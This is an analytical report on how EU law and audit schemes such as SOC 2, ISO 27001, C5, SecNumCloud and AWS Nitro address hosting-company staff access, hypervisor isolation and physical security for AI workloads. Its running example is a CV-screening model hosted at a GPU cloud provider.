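The GDPR already applies to the CVs. An employer that uses the screening service is normally the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process the data. The CV-screening company is then its processor, and the neocloud is a sub-processor. Article 28 requires a contract between the employer and the screening company, and another between the screening company and the neocloud. The second contract must oblige the neocloud to provide all the information needed to show that it meets its obligations under the article, and to allow audits, including inspections.

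Those obligations include taking the security measures required by Article 32, which must suit the risk, and ensuring that everyone authorised to handle the data commits to confidentiality. Neither article mentions hypervisors or background checks. The CV-screening company can reasonably argue that a hosting company can't demonstrate adequate security without explaining who can dump a guest's memory. But hosting companies' standard terms often direct customers to an audit report before allowing any inspection.

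The Commission's optional 2021 contract template for processors is a little more specific. It calls for a concrete description of the security measures. Its suggested headings include the physical security of the premises and event logging, but hypervisor isolation and staff vetting have no headings of their own.

Article 28 also gives customers some control over sub-processors. The neocloud needs the customer's authorisation before it brings one in. If that authorisation is general, the neocloud must announce changes so that the customer can object. Many cloud companies therefore publish a list of sub-processors, typically with each firm's name, location and task. The data-centre owner may be missing from the list, because a landlord whose technicians replace parts and never log in arguably processes no personal data, although a technician who stole an unencrypted drive would have the personal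 data stored on it.

If someone copies the CVs, the hosting company must notify its customer without undue delay after becoming aware of it. This duty does not cover a stolen model unless the model's weights contain personal data.

### What NIS2 requires, and who hears about it

NIS2 contains the most detailed rules on the neocloud's staff. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets them out for cloud companies and data-centre operators, among others. Its recitals state that employees may misuse their access rights, and suggest checking a person's criminal record or past professional duties where the role justifies it. They also list insider threat among the dangers to a company's physical environment.

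The regulation's annex, on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, turns this into requirements. The company must decide which roles need a background check and, as far as feasible, carry it out before the person starts. It must restrict administrators' privileges as much as possible, control entry to its premises, monitor the premises continuously for intruders, and keep its administration network separate from its operational network. Where appropriate, its logs must record physical access, all privileged access and what administrators do with their accounts.

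The annex does not mention hypervisors. Its general rules on access and on separating systems would apply to them, but those rules set no standard for keeping a guest's memory private.

A neocloud that follows these rules will hold much of the evidence that the CV-screening company wants, but under NIS2 it is accountable to the national authority, not to its customers. The neocloud must communicate its top-level security policy to "relevant interested external parties", which might include customers, but this policy can be very general. If the neocloud decides that a requirement marked "where appropriate" does not suit it, it must record its reasons but has no duty to send them to customers.

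For a cloud company, any suspected malicious act that compromises the confidentiality or integrity of data related to its service is a significant incident, however few customers it affects. The company must send the authority an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. This seems to cover an administrator who copies one tenant's model. NIS2 also requires the company to tell customers, where appropriate, about significant incidents that are likely to harm the provision of the service. Secretly copying a model doesn't harm the provision of the service, so the authority could learn of the theft while the model's owner does not. A separate criterion for significant incidents covers stolen trade secrets, but only the hosting company's own.

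Under the final Article 8(d), compromised physical access is enough to make an incident at a data-centre operator significant. EUDCA, a trade body for European data centres, had asked the Commission to drop the draft's Article 8(d) for operators that rent out space to other firms, but the final version has no exception for them. The operator that rents space to the neocloud would therefore have to report a break-in to the authority.

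The annex also governs the neocloud's contracts with its own suppliers. Where appropriate, these must cover background checks on the supplier's employees, prompt notice of incidents, subcontracting, and a right to audit or to receive audit reports. The neocloud should therefore be able to get from its landlord the same kind of information that its own tenants want from it. The CV-screening company may also be entitled to such clauses. NIS2 counts software sold as an online service as cloud computing, so a screening company of at least medium size could itself fall under the regulation. It would then have to seek these terms from the neocloud or record why they were not appropriate.

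### DORA's stronger rights for financial firms

DORA has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and other financial firms. Their contracts for computing services must state where the supplier will process data and how it will protect that data. If the service supports a "critical or important function", Article 30 also requires the contract to give the firm and its supervisor unrestricted rights to enter, inspect and audit, and to take copies of relevant documents on site. The parties may agree on other forms of assurance where an inspection would affect other customers' rights, which is likely on shared servers.

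A bank that runs its own credit-scoring model at the neocloud might therefore send an inspector to see who opens the racks and ask how the hypervisor keeps guests apart. DORA does not list these topics, but the inspector can raise them. A bank that buys credit scores from another company has rights against that company first, and needs the contracts further down the chain to extend those rights to the neocloud. The CV-screening company is not a financial firm, and even if it sells to a bank, recruitment is unlikely to count as a critical function.

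| Rule | Who receives the information | Physical access | Hypervisor isolation | Staff vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | Customer with a high-risk system | If necessary for compliance | If necessary for compliance | If necessary for compliance |
| GDPR, Articles 28 and 32 | Customer, for personal data | Under the general security duty; a heading in the optional template | Under the general security duty | Confidentiality commitment only |
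| NIS2 and Regulation 2024/2690 | National authority; customers hear of some incidents | Controls required | Not named; general access rules apply | Background checks required for chosen roles |
| DORA, Article 30 | Financial firm and its supervisor | Open to inspection for critical functions | Open to inspection for critical functions | Open to inspection for critical functions |

No rule specifically obliges the neocloud to tell an ordinary customer about physical access, staff vetting or hypervisor isolation. The customer has to argue that it needs the information to comply with the AI Act, or that the neocloud can't show that it protects personal data properly without disclosing it. The legal basis is weakest for hypervisor isolation, because none of the four laws mentions the hypervisor, whereas NIS2 at least requires controls on physical access and vetting that an authority can check.

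### Staff-access logs and approval schemes

The largest cloud companies publish more than these laws require. Google's Access Transparency logs its employees' access to customer content, though customers have to switch it on. According to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency and Access Approval*, entries appear in near real time, and support and engineering staff need a valid business justification for any access.

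Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists five cases in which the log does not record access. The law may forbid Google to tell the customer. The customer may have given the Google employee access through its own permission settings, in which case a different log records the activity. Two more cases are when the employee views only resource names, or views something other than customer data, such as the average size of records across many customers. The last case is access by Google's standard automated systems, running code that has passed a security and privacy review by several people. This exception is sensible, since a cloud's software handles customer data constantly, but it means the customer has to rely on that review.

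Whether staff access is logged also depends on the product. Google Cloud's *Supported services* lists Compute Engine, which rents out virtual machines, without any caveat. For Vertex AI, its managed AI platform, it warns that staff access "isn't always logged", and a Google Cloud listing repeats the warning under the platform's newer name, Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. One gap is that Google Cloud does not log staff access where a customer uses its own container to serve a model that it trained itself. If the CV-screening company moved its model from a virtual machine to the managed platform in this way, it would lose log entries even though Google would be running more of the layers.

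Access Approval goes further by making Google staff ask first. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, an authorised person at the customer must approve the request before access begins and can revoke the approval later. The same five exclusions apply. Google may approve a request automatically to deal with an urgent outage, and it marks this in the log. It switches off automatic approval for some of its European data-control products. Cloudaware notes that Access Approval requires one of Google's two higher support levels, so a small company may have to pay extra for it.

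Microsoft has a similar scheme, Customer Lockbox, which covers Azure virtual machines and its hosted OpenAI service. A support engineer who can't solve a problem with ordinary tools requests temporary extra permissions. If the work requires direct access to customer data, the customer gets an email and has four days to respond. If the customer doesn't respond, the request expires and the engineer gets no access. An approval lasts for a stated period. The customer needs a paid support plan, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) adds that an administrator must enable the scheme for the whole organisation.

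Microsoft's exceptions are broader than Google's in one respect. Its engineers can bypass Lockbox in an emergency, which includes investigating a security or abuse incident as well as restoring a failed service. Lockbox also doesn't cover legal demands for data or accidental exposure, such as when network staff capture traffic while looking for a fault. Microsoft says that emergencies are rare and mostly don't involve customer data, and that auditors check the controls. In *Azure for secure worldwide public sector cloud adoption*, Microsoft promises to report a breach of customer data within 72 hours of "incident declaration". The 72 hours start when Microsoft declares an incident, which may be well after the breach.

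Both schemes give the CV-screening company evidence for its risk assessment and discourage casual snooping. But the hosting company writes the log and runs the approval system. An administrator who bypassed the normal tools would presumably leave no log entry, and nothing suggests that either scheme would detect a technician removing a drive. The hosting company's staff therefore remain trusted in the sense used earlier.

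Neoclouds appear to offer less. Conference Intel's *Pattern matching and head scratching with our new friends The Neoclouds* (2026), an AI-written summary of a 2026 talk by the security practitioner Matthew Gladney, describes them as selling GPU computing "often with a thin layer of additional services". CoreWeave promises to limit staff access to "critical operations", but a policy is weaker than a log customers can read or an access request they can refuse. On one page, Civo advises customers to ask whether they will be told about emergency access and who can inspect the record of administrators' actions. It lists its certificates there but doesn't answer these questions for its own cloud. These are only two companies, and other neoclouds may do better or may offer more to customers who negotiate.

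### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Hosting companies have good reason not to publish everything. A list of employees with emergency access would help anyone looking for someone to bribe, and a list of unpatched servers would help almost any attacker. Schnurr regards information about the cybersecurity of inputs as particularly sensitive for this reason. He also worries that a supplier with many customers could receive so many broad or speculative requests that it would be slow to answer the legitimate ones.

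Schnurr proposes that suppliers choose how to disclose information based on how sensitive it is. They could publish general descriptions and share more sensitive material under confidentiality agreements. The most sensitive details, such as vulnerabilities, could go to a regulator or to a trusted third party that verifies them and keeps them secret. The supplier and customer can arrange for a third party by contract. Sending the information to a regulator instead of the customer is harder, because Article 25(4) makes the system provider the recipient, and Schnurr thinks this would need official guidance.

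Confidentiality agreements resolve much of the objection to disclosure, but an attacker could sign one and become a tenant, since public clouds accept almost anyone. A neocloud can't sensibly give its floor plans to every customer. It is safer to have an independent auditor see the plans and report only conclusions, as the large companies already do. Microsoft, for example, provides audit reports and data-protection documents through an online portal (Microsoft, 2026).

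Security also justifies withholding less than a reluctant neocloud might claim. An attacker gains little from learning that a company checks its administrators' backgrounds or tells customers after an emergency login, so a neocloud has a weak case for refusing to answer such questions on security grounds. Google and Microsoft both publish the exceptions to their schemes in some detail, and those exceptions would help a dishonest employee more than most of what the CV-screening company wants to know.

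### Questions for the neocloud

The table below marks the possible sources of an answer to each question at a typical neocloud. "Contract" means a contract clause or a document that the neocloud provides under a confidentiality agreement. Some companies publish answers that others give only on request.

| Question | What would answer it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Which layers do you administer on the product we rent, including the operating-system image? | Public documents | A responsibility table for that product |
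| Which certificates do you hold, and which sub-processors do you use? | Public documents | Whether the list includes the data-centre owner |
| Who can open our rack, and does anyone accompany them? | Contract | Duties that also bind the landlord |
| If a technician removes a drive, who holds the key to it? | Contract | Keys stored away from the server |
| How many people can log in to our host or its management controller? | Contract | A count that includes contractors and support staff |
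| Which of those people do you vet, and how? | Contract | The roles covered and whether the check comes before access |
| What counts as an emergency, and will you tell us afterwards? | Contract | A deadline for telling the customer |
| Can we read the log of administrators' actions on our server? | Contract | The exceptions, and how long the log lasts |
| Can any tool on the host or network card read our server's memory? | Contract | The tool's name and who can use it |
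| How do you clear GPU memory before the next tenant arrives? | Contract | The method and a record that it ran |
| Will you tell us if someone copies our model but no personal data? | Contract | An incident clause that covers weights |
| Is the hypervisor under our machine today the one you described? | Nothing | A document cannot show what is running now |
| Has an administrator read our data outside your procedures? | Nothing | An empty log is weak evidence |

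The neocloud can still answer the last two questions in a signed statement. If the statement were false and the CV-screening company found out, the company could claim damages.

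## How auditors treat the layers a customer cannot inspect

A signed statement about the hypervisor is more credible if someone independent has checked it, but the AI Act does not require an outside assessment for most high-risk AI systems.

### Who assesses a high-risk system

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the system provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* assigns this assessment to the system provider itself for nearly all the uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit scoring. This procedure, called internal control, does not involve notified bodies, the independent organisations that national authorities approve to assess products.

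Annex VI sets out the steps, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also checks that its development process and later monitoring match that documentation. If the CV-screening company's file describes the hosting as "one server with eight GPUs" and omits the hypervisor, only the company's own staff are responsible for noticing the omission.

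National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can demand the file later, most likely after a complaint or an incident. A large employer may also send its own auditor to read it before buying. According to a recital in the amending regulation (Council of the EU, 2026), biometrics is currently the only listed use for which the Act provides for assessment by notified bodies. The Commission can extend this assessment to recruitment and the other self-assessed uses, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

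A company that sells a biometric system, such as face recognition, may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where available, common specifications that the Commission adopts instead. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. No such standard exists yet for the Act's cybersecurity requirement. If that is still true in December 2027, and the Commission has adopted no common specifications, face-recognition companies will have to go to a notified body.

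AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, which may or may not involve a notified body. The amending regulation strengthened the assessment for these products by adding the provisions on periodic audits and visits and a check of the quality management system. The notified bodies that already assess such products can also cover the AI requirements under certain conditions, although some will know far more about the products than about hypervisors. They must apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months of the amending regulation's entry into force. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) says the regulation enters into force on 27 July 2026, which puts the deadline in late January 2028.

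### What a notified body can ask for

The European Commission's *Annex VII* lets a notified body demand further evidence or tests from the system provider. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the body, it must carry out adequate ones itself. It can access the training data where relevant and, as a last resort, the model and its parameters. If the system doesn't conform, the body must refuse a certificate and give detailed reasons.

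These powers are less useful for the layers below the guest operating system. Tests run from inside a rented virtual machine may reveal some weaknesses, but they can't show how many people at the neocloud have a login to the host. Examining the model's parameters won't show whether somebody else has copied them.

The notified body can also visit the premises where "the design, development, testing of the AI systems is taking place". If the face-recognition company tests its software on rented GPUs, those premises arguably include the data centre. But Annex VII requires the system provider, not the neocloud or its landlord, to allow the visit, and the provider doesn't control access to the landlord's building. The provider would need a contractual right of access that extends to the notified body, and it might ask for one as part of the "technical access and other assistance" that Article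 25(4) requires it to agree with suppliers.

### The claim that an auditor "will flag a non-conformity"

Lyceum Technology, a GPU cloud company, describes a much stricter regime. Its *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment* (2026) warns that if a company uses a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud firms, and can't "definitively prove" the location of processing, the isolation of the hypervisor or the access controls on data-centre staff, "the auditor will flag a non-conformity". Lyceum gains if readers believe this warning, because it rents out GPUs from Paris and Finland and advises readers to move high-risk workloads to European hosting companies.

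The law supports part of Lyceum's claim. Article 11's documentation rule and recital 76 give a notified body reason to ask who controls the hypervisor. If the body can't judge from the answers whether the system meets Article 15, it would have good grounds to withhold the certificate. Lyceum is also right that hosting companies often hold the evidence and that customers should ask for it before they sign.

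But the CV-screening company has no outside auditor, and neither do most other companies with systems on the Act's list. Lyceum describes both assessment routes correctly, then writes as though every company used the one with a notified body. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, not definitive proof of it, so an assessor could accept good but incomplete evidence about a hypervisor where the risk is modest. The Act does not treat hyperscalers more strictly than smaller hosting companies, and the largest clouds often publish more about staff access than neoclouds do.

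Lyceum proposes a dedicated machine, which it describes as "exclusively yours" and says nobody else accesses. Renting a whole server removes the other tenants but not the hosting company. With a managed inference product like Lyceum's, the hosting company probably also controls most of the software beneath the model. An assessor who has doubts about hypervisor administrators at a hyperscaler should ask Lyceum the same questions.

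The page is also inconsistent about where data must be kept. Lyceum warns that shared endpoints from American companies violate "data residency requirements", but elsewhere correctly notes that the AI Act imposes none. Lyceum is more careful when it states that a hosting company can't confer compliance on its customer, and that testing the infrastructure doesn't discharge the system provider's duty under Article 15. It could defensibly warn that a notified body, where there is one, may refuse a certificate if it can't judge the hosting from the file.

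### The draft cybersecurity standard

A harmonised standard could set out what assessors should expect about hosting. The relevant draft, *prEN 18282* from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, is meant to support the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The enquiry, the stage when national members comment on the draft, began on 7 May 2026. Germany's standards body, DIN (2026), took public comments until 15 July. Publication is forecast for 12 January 2027, less than eleven months before the requirements start for listed uses.

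The draft standard prEN 18282 mostly does not cover hosting. Its introduction says that an AI system's security also depends on the underlying infrastructure, but that conventional cybersecurity requirements for that infrastructure "remain applicable but are outside the scope of this document". DIN's project page, *prEN 18282* (2026), likewise describes the draft as addressing AI systems and "not conventional cybersecurity". The draft's measures cover poisoned data, poisoned models, inputs crafted to mislead a model, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, and none of the headings concerns a hypervisor or the people who run it.

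The draft's definitions cover more than its measures do. "Model theft" includes copying a model through direct access, and counts as a confidentiality attack. "Model input theft" covers unauthorised access to what users feed into the model. An administrator who keeps a dump of the guest's memory could commit both, by copying the weights and the CVs. These definitions would support reading Article 15 to cover copying as well as tampering, though a standard can't determine what the law means. The draft also requires the system provider to determine the system's assets and its "operating and deployment circumstances". A file that met this requirement would presumably mention the rented server, though the draft doesn't specify how to secure one.

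The text of prEN 18282 may change little before publication. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for late AI standards, which allows the two bodies to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry result and hold the comments for the next version. If they use it here, anyone who asked in the summer of 2026 for a clause on hosting may have to wait for the second edition.

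Publication alone creates no presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews a published standard against the Act and cites it only if it reflects the law accurately. The Commission cited EN 18286, the standard on quality management, on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Lyceum's statement that the Commission has cited no standard under the Act is therefore out of date. The citation doesn't help with the hypervisor, because a well-run quality system can still rely on poor information about the hosting company.

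The draft's limits could be a particular problem for manufacturers of regulated products. Some product laws let them avoid a third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards, but they may do so only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It is debatable whether a standard that excludes conventional security fully covers Article 15. The draft's annex on its relationship to the Act, or the Commission's citation, may settle this.

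### SOC 2 reports

An assessor has to rely on ordinary security audits for the layers that the draft leaves out. Many hosting companies offer a SOC 2 report first, and its structure best shows how evidence passes up a chain of suppliers.

SOC 2 is an American scheme in which an accounting firm examines a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. The company describes its own system and chooses its own controls, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls meet the criteria. Two neoclouds can therefore hold clean reports while controlling their administrators quite differently.

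A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, so it is weak evidence for a system that will run for years. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Suppose the neocloud's policy requires a manager to approve every new login to a host. For a type 1 report, the auditor would check that the policy existed and made sense. For a type 2 report, the auditor would also sample the logins created during the period and look for the approvals. The type 2 report lists each test and any exceptions, so a reader can see, for example, that two of 25 approvals were missing.

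The criteria require restrictions on physical entry to data centres and on access to systems. Staff vetting is usually one of the listed controls, and the auditor tests it by checking whether a sample of new employees had background checks before they started. The criteria don't mention hypervisors. If the neocloud states in its description that it keeps tenants apart, the auditor may inspect the settings on a few hosts. The auditor normally doesn't attack the hypervisor, though the report may record that the neocloud paid another firm for a penetration test. A clean report doesn't show that administrators are unable to read a guest's memory, because the neocloud probably never claimed this.

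A company that depends on a supplier must choose how its audit report treats that supplier. Under the inclusive method, the report describes the supplier's relevant controls and the auditor tests them. This requires the supplier's cooperation, including a written statement about its controls, and is uncommon between unrelated companies. Under the carve-out method, the report names the supplier's service and lists the controls that the company assumes the supplier has, but the auditor doesn't test them. The auditor does test how the company monitors the supplier, though this monitoring may consist only of an employee reading the supplier's own report once a year.

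The report also lists controls that the neocloud leaves to the customer. For example, it might assume that customers encrypt their disks, remove former employees' accounts and keep their guest operating systems up to date. If a customer doesn't do these things, the auditor's opinion gives it little protection. These lists are usually near the end of a long document, so a reader who stops at the opinion will miss them.

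### ISO certificates

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that an accredited body has audited a company's information security management system, which covers how the company identifies risks, chooses controls and checks that they work. The certificate normally lasts three years, with surveillance audits in between. The 2022 edition of the standard has an annex of 93 controls, including staff screening, physical entry and privileged access rights, but none is specific to hypervisors. A company may exclude a control if it explains why in its statement of applicability.

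The certificate is short, and its most important part for an outside reader is the scope statement, which gives the activities and often the sites that the audit covered. "Operation of GPU cloud services from the Frankfurt and Oslo data centres" covers a server in Oslo, but "Development and support of cloud services at the Berlin office" may not cover any server. A reader also needs the statement of applicability to know which controls the company uses. The auditor's tests and findings appear only in the audit report, which companies rarely share.

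ISO/IEC 27017 adds guidance for cloud services, and its 2015 edition, which AESIA cites, is more relevant to the hypervisor than ISO/IEC 27001. It asks cloud companies to keep each customer's virtual environment separate from other customers and unauthorised people. Its guidance also covers separating the company's internal administration from the resources customers use, and calls for hardened virtual machines and documented, monitored procedures for administrators. Because it is a code of practice, auditors usually check it as an addition to an ISO/IEC 27001 audit. A certificate that mentions it doesn't show how strong the separation is, or whether an authorised administrator can still save a virtual machine's memory to a file.

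For all such documents, Lyceum Technology sensibly advises looking at the actual certificate or report. Some hosting companies advertise a "path to" certification, but Lyceum says this has no assurance value.

### C5 and SecNumCloud

The BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office, publishes the C5 catalogue. Like a SOC 2 audit, a C5 audit results in a type 1 or type 2 report and allows carve-outs. But the BSI sets detailed criteria for cloud services, so a company has less freedom to choose what the auditor will test. The BSI circulated a draft successor to the 2020 edition in 2025, so a reader should check which edition a report uses.

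The 2020 edition covers physical entry, checks on whether staff are trustworthy, and the separation of customers' data on shared machines. One criterion requires the cloud company to tell a customer when its employees have read or written the customer's unencrypted data without prior consent, unless the contract rules this out. For the CV-screening company, this is more useful than any specific disclosure provision in the four EU laws. But the neocloud can only report access it notices, and the auditor tests the notification procedure without establishing that every access triggered it. A type 2 report describes the tests and their results but doesn't show whether a memory dump would appear in the records.

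France's SecNumCloud is stricter about who may operate the service. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, grants the qualification after an approved assessor examines the service. Version 3.2, from 2022, builds on ISO/IEC 27001 and adds requirements on physical zones, staff selection, administrators' workstations and separation between customers. It also requires the provider to have its head office in the EU and limits non-EU ownership, to protect customers from foreign laws that could compel disclosure.

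A SecNumCloud qualification is probably the strongest of these signals about a hosting company's organisation, but it mainly controls who the administrators are and how they work. It doesn't show that they can't read memory, and the public list of qualified services doesn't include the assessors' findings. The qualification also applies only to a named service, so a company could have a qualified virtual-machine service and sell GPUs through another product that ANSSI has never assessed.

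| Scheme | Physical access | Hypervisor isolation | Staff | What a reader cannot learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, type 2 | Tested, unless carved out | Tested if the company describes it | Samples of approvals, access reviews and vetting | Whether controls work in carved-out layers |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | In the list of controls | No specific control | Screening and privileged access | Test results, and often the controls chosen |
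| ISO/IEC 27017 | Little beyond ISO/IEC 27001 | Guidance on separating customers and administration | Documented and monitored procedures | The strength of the separation |
| C5, type 2 | Detailed criteria, unless carved out | Separation of customers' data | Vetting, and notice of access to unencrypted data | Whether every access left a record |
| SecNumCloud | Detailed requirements by zone | Separation of customers | Selection, workstations and supervision | The assessors' detailed findings |

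Some neoclouds have none of these. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* reports that the research firm, in its first ratings of GPU clouds, criticised some of the lowest-rated companies for lacking even basic certifications such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001. Others in that group resold GPUs from underlying hosts that had no SOC 2 report. The companies may have improved since then, but reselling adds another firm to the chain, and the customer may not know its name. A high rating doesn't replace an audit report, because the ratings depend heavily on performance criteria such as networking and storage.

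### Following the reports down the chain

Suppose the CV-screening company prepares its assessment in autumn 2027 and collects every report it can get. It has its own SOC 2 type 2 report, because large employers ask for one. The neocloud supplies its type 2 report under a confidentiality agreement. The landlord won't deal with the company directly, but the neocloud passes on the landlord's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and, after some persuasion, its SOC 2 report. The report contents below are invented but typical.

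| Report | What the auditor tested | What the report leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| CV-screening company's SOC 2 | Its engineers' access to the guest operating system and the model | The host and the building, to the neocloud |
| Neocloud's SOC 2 | Host logins, vetting of its own staff, network separation between tenants | The building and its technicians, to the landlord; disk encryption, to tenants |
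| Landlord's SOC 2 | Doors, badges, cameras and visitor records | Approval and supervision of work on customers' machines, to those customers |

The CV-screening company's report carves out the neocloud, and the neocloud's report carves out the landlord. The neocloud and the landlord each have their own report, but together the reports leave a gap when a drive fails. The neocloud opens a ticket, and one of the landlord's technicians removes the drive.

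The neocloud's report assumes that the landlord controls what its technicians do with the parts they remove. The landlord's report assumes that its customer, the neocloud, supervises the work and accounts for each part. Neither auditor checked whether removed drives are shredded, because each report assigns the task to the other company. The CV-screening company's auditor didn't check either, having carved out everything below the guest operating system. All three reports can therefore carry clean opinions even if a technician still has an old drive full of CVs.

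To find a gap like this, a reader has to compare the lists of assumed controls at the back of each report. For each control the neocloud expects of its landlord, the landlord's report should include a test that covers the same building and roughly the same dates. The ISO certificate shows that the landlord manages security systematically, but it doesn't fill the gap, because it contains no test of how technicians handle drives and may not cover the building where the server is.

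The hypervisor has a different problem, which comparing carve-outs would not reveal because this layer is inside the audited system. The neocloud's auditor confirmed some useful facts: 14 people have host logins, a manager reviews the list every quarter, and the neocloud vetted the recent hires in the sample. But the neocloud listed no control against an administrator dumping a guest's memory, so the auditor had no such control to test. The report therefore leaves the CV-screening company's main question about the hypervisor unanswered.

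The period a report covers can leave further gaps. If the neocloud's report covers the year to March 2027, the only evidence for the months since then is a letter in which the neocloud states that nothing important has changed. The auditor normally doesn't test that statement. If the neocloud launched its eight-GPU virtual machines in May, the report's description of the system may not include them.

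### What an auditor can do about a gap

The CV-screening company is assessed under internal control, so its auditor is its own compliance officer or a consultant. An employer's auditor or, for a face-recognition system, a notified body would be more independent but face the same gaps. Each can handle a gap in several ways, and the right one depends on whether evidence exists and how much harm the gap could cause.

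An auditor can start by asking for more evidence. The neocloud could provide its repair tickets, the serial numbers of removed drives and the matching destruction certificates. For the hypervisor, it could provide a sample of administrators' session logs and demonstrate whether the memory-dump command leaves an entry. A notified body can request this evidence from the system provider under Annex VII, but the provider has to get it from its suppliers. It may not succeed, because a small customer renting one server has little commercial influence.

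The company can also add a compensating control, which reduces the risk without closing the original gap. If it encrypts its disks inside the guest and keeps the keys on another company's servers, a lost drive matters much less and nobody needs to trace it. This is cheap and probably the best answer to the drive problem. It doesn't solve the hypervisor problem, because a memory dump would probably still contain the keys. The compensating control for that problem is confidential computing, and an assessor would need evidence that it is switched on and correctly configured.

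If neither works, the company may accept the remaining risk. Article 9 of the AI Act requires it to judge that the residual risks to health, safety and fundamental rights are acceptable. The file should record what an administrator could do, how likely they are to do it, and which controls make the risk tolerable. An altered score could lose a candidate a job, so the company needs a convincing argument for accepting that risk. It has more freedom to accept the risk that its own model is stolen, because that mainly harms the company itself. A self-assessing company also has an incentive to find its own risks acceptable, and nobody has to approve its judgement beforehand.

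An outside auditor might instead record a scope limitation because it couldn't examine the hosting layers. In an attestation such as SOC 2 or C5, an auditor who can't get enough evidence on something within the agreed scope may have to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. A carve-out avoids this by excluding the supplier's controls from the scope at the start. This is legitimate as long as the reader notices the exclusion, but it means an auditor can give a clean opinion without having examined those controls.

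Annex VII has no equivalent of a qualified opinion. The notified body either issues or refuses a certificate, though it can attach conditions for the certificate's validity. A sensible condition might be that the system runs only on confidential virtual machines, or only at a hosting company with a current type 2 report covering the product in use. Either condition would let the notified body account for a hypervisor it can't inspect without implying that it had inspected it.

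The last option is a finding of non-conformity, which is clearly right when the evidence contradicts the file, for instance if the company claims that its disks are encrypted but stores the key unprotected on the same server. It is also reasonable when the file doesn't mention the neocloud, because the documentation then fails its purpose under Article 11. If the company has described the administrators' access honestly, obtained the available reports and added proportionate controls, a finding based only on the lack of definitive proof would be hard to justify, because no customer of an ordinary cloud could provide such proof.

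The outcome may not last, because hosting arrangements change. A company with a notified-body certificate must tell the notified body about any intended change that could affect compliance, which would probably include a move to a neocloud with weaker reports. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment. Under internal control, the CV-screening company must reassess its system after a substantial modification, but the company itself initially decides whether a new hosting company counts as one.

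## Designs that keep the hypervisor and staff out of the workload

The neocloud's auditor could count the people with host logins but could not show that they cannot read a guest's memory. Two kinds of design aim to prevent this access. In the first, the hosting company builds servers that give its own staff no way to log in or read memory, as AWS has done with its Nitro System. In the second, the company offers servers whose processors encrypt each guest's memory with a key that the company never holds.

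### AWS's Nitro System

Administrators can log in to an ordinary hypervisor's host and run commands there. AWS set out to prevent this with Nitro, which it rolled out in 2017, according to AWSInsider (2024). *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a talk by an Amazon vice president, describes three parts. Separate cards handle networking, storage and overall control of the server. A security chip guards the firmware against unauthorised changes. The third part is a very small hypervisor with no command line, remote login server or network software. It takes a few commands, such as starting or stopping a virtual machine, from a controller elsewhere in the system. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, Nitro components in production never start an outbound connection. They wait for a command, check it, act on it and return the result.

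AWS employees who maintain a server can use only a limited set of administrative commands, all of them authenticated and logged. AWS states that none of these commands gives access to customer data and that even its most privileged staff can't bypass this restriction. A rogue AWS administrator would have no equivalent of the command that saves a guest's memory to a file. Wilson adds that the restriction is written into AWS's service terms and also covers AI accelerators such as GPUs.

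Customers still have to trust AWS as a company, because it writes and signs the software on every host. They no longer depend on the honesty of each administrator, but they do depend on AWS's engineering and its process for approving changes. AWS goes too far when it claims on its product page, quoted by AWSInsider, that Nitro eliminates "the possibility of human error and tampering", because people still write and update the software.

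### What NCC Group reviewed and left out

AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review Nitro in late 2022. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of the report, examine seven claims:

1. AWS staff have no way to log in to a host.
2. No administrative command can access customer content on a host.
3. Staff have no way to access content on a host's own storage or on encrypted network volumes.
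4. Staff have no way to access encrypted data as it crosses the network.
5. Every administrative command requires authentication and authorisation.
6. AWS logs every use of these commands.
7. Hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can put code on a host directly.

Redford and Kuan concluded that the design fully supports all seven claims. In the English wording that AWS quotes, they "found no gaps in the Nitro System" that would compromise the claims. They also describe useful safeguards, including operator access tokens that expire quickly and quotas that limit how many servers one operator can affect in a given period. The design has no emergency procedure for bypassing the protections, whereas Microsoft's engineers can bypass Customer Lockbox in an emergency.

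The review was narrower than the conclusion suggests. Redford and Kuan interviewed Nitro engineers and read AWS's documents, but ran no hands-on tests and did not examine the implementation in depth. They excluded the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards and their software, and the physical security of the data centres. Those parts have to enforce most of the seven claims. NCC Group says it can't attest that the system AWS built matches the design, and it gives no assurance about later changes, including any AWS is forced to make.

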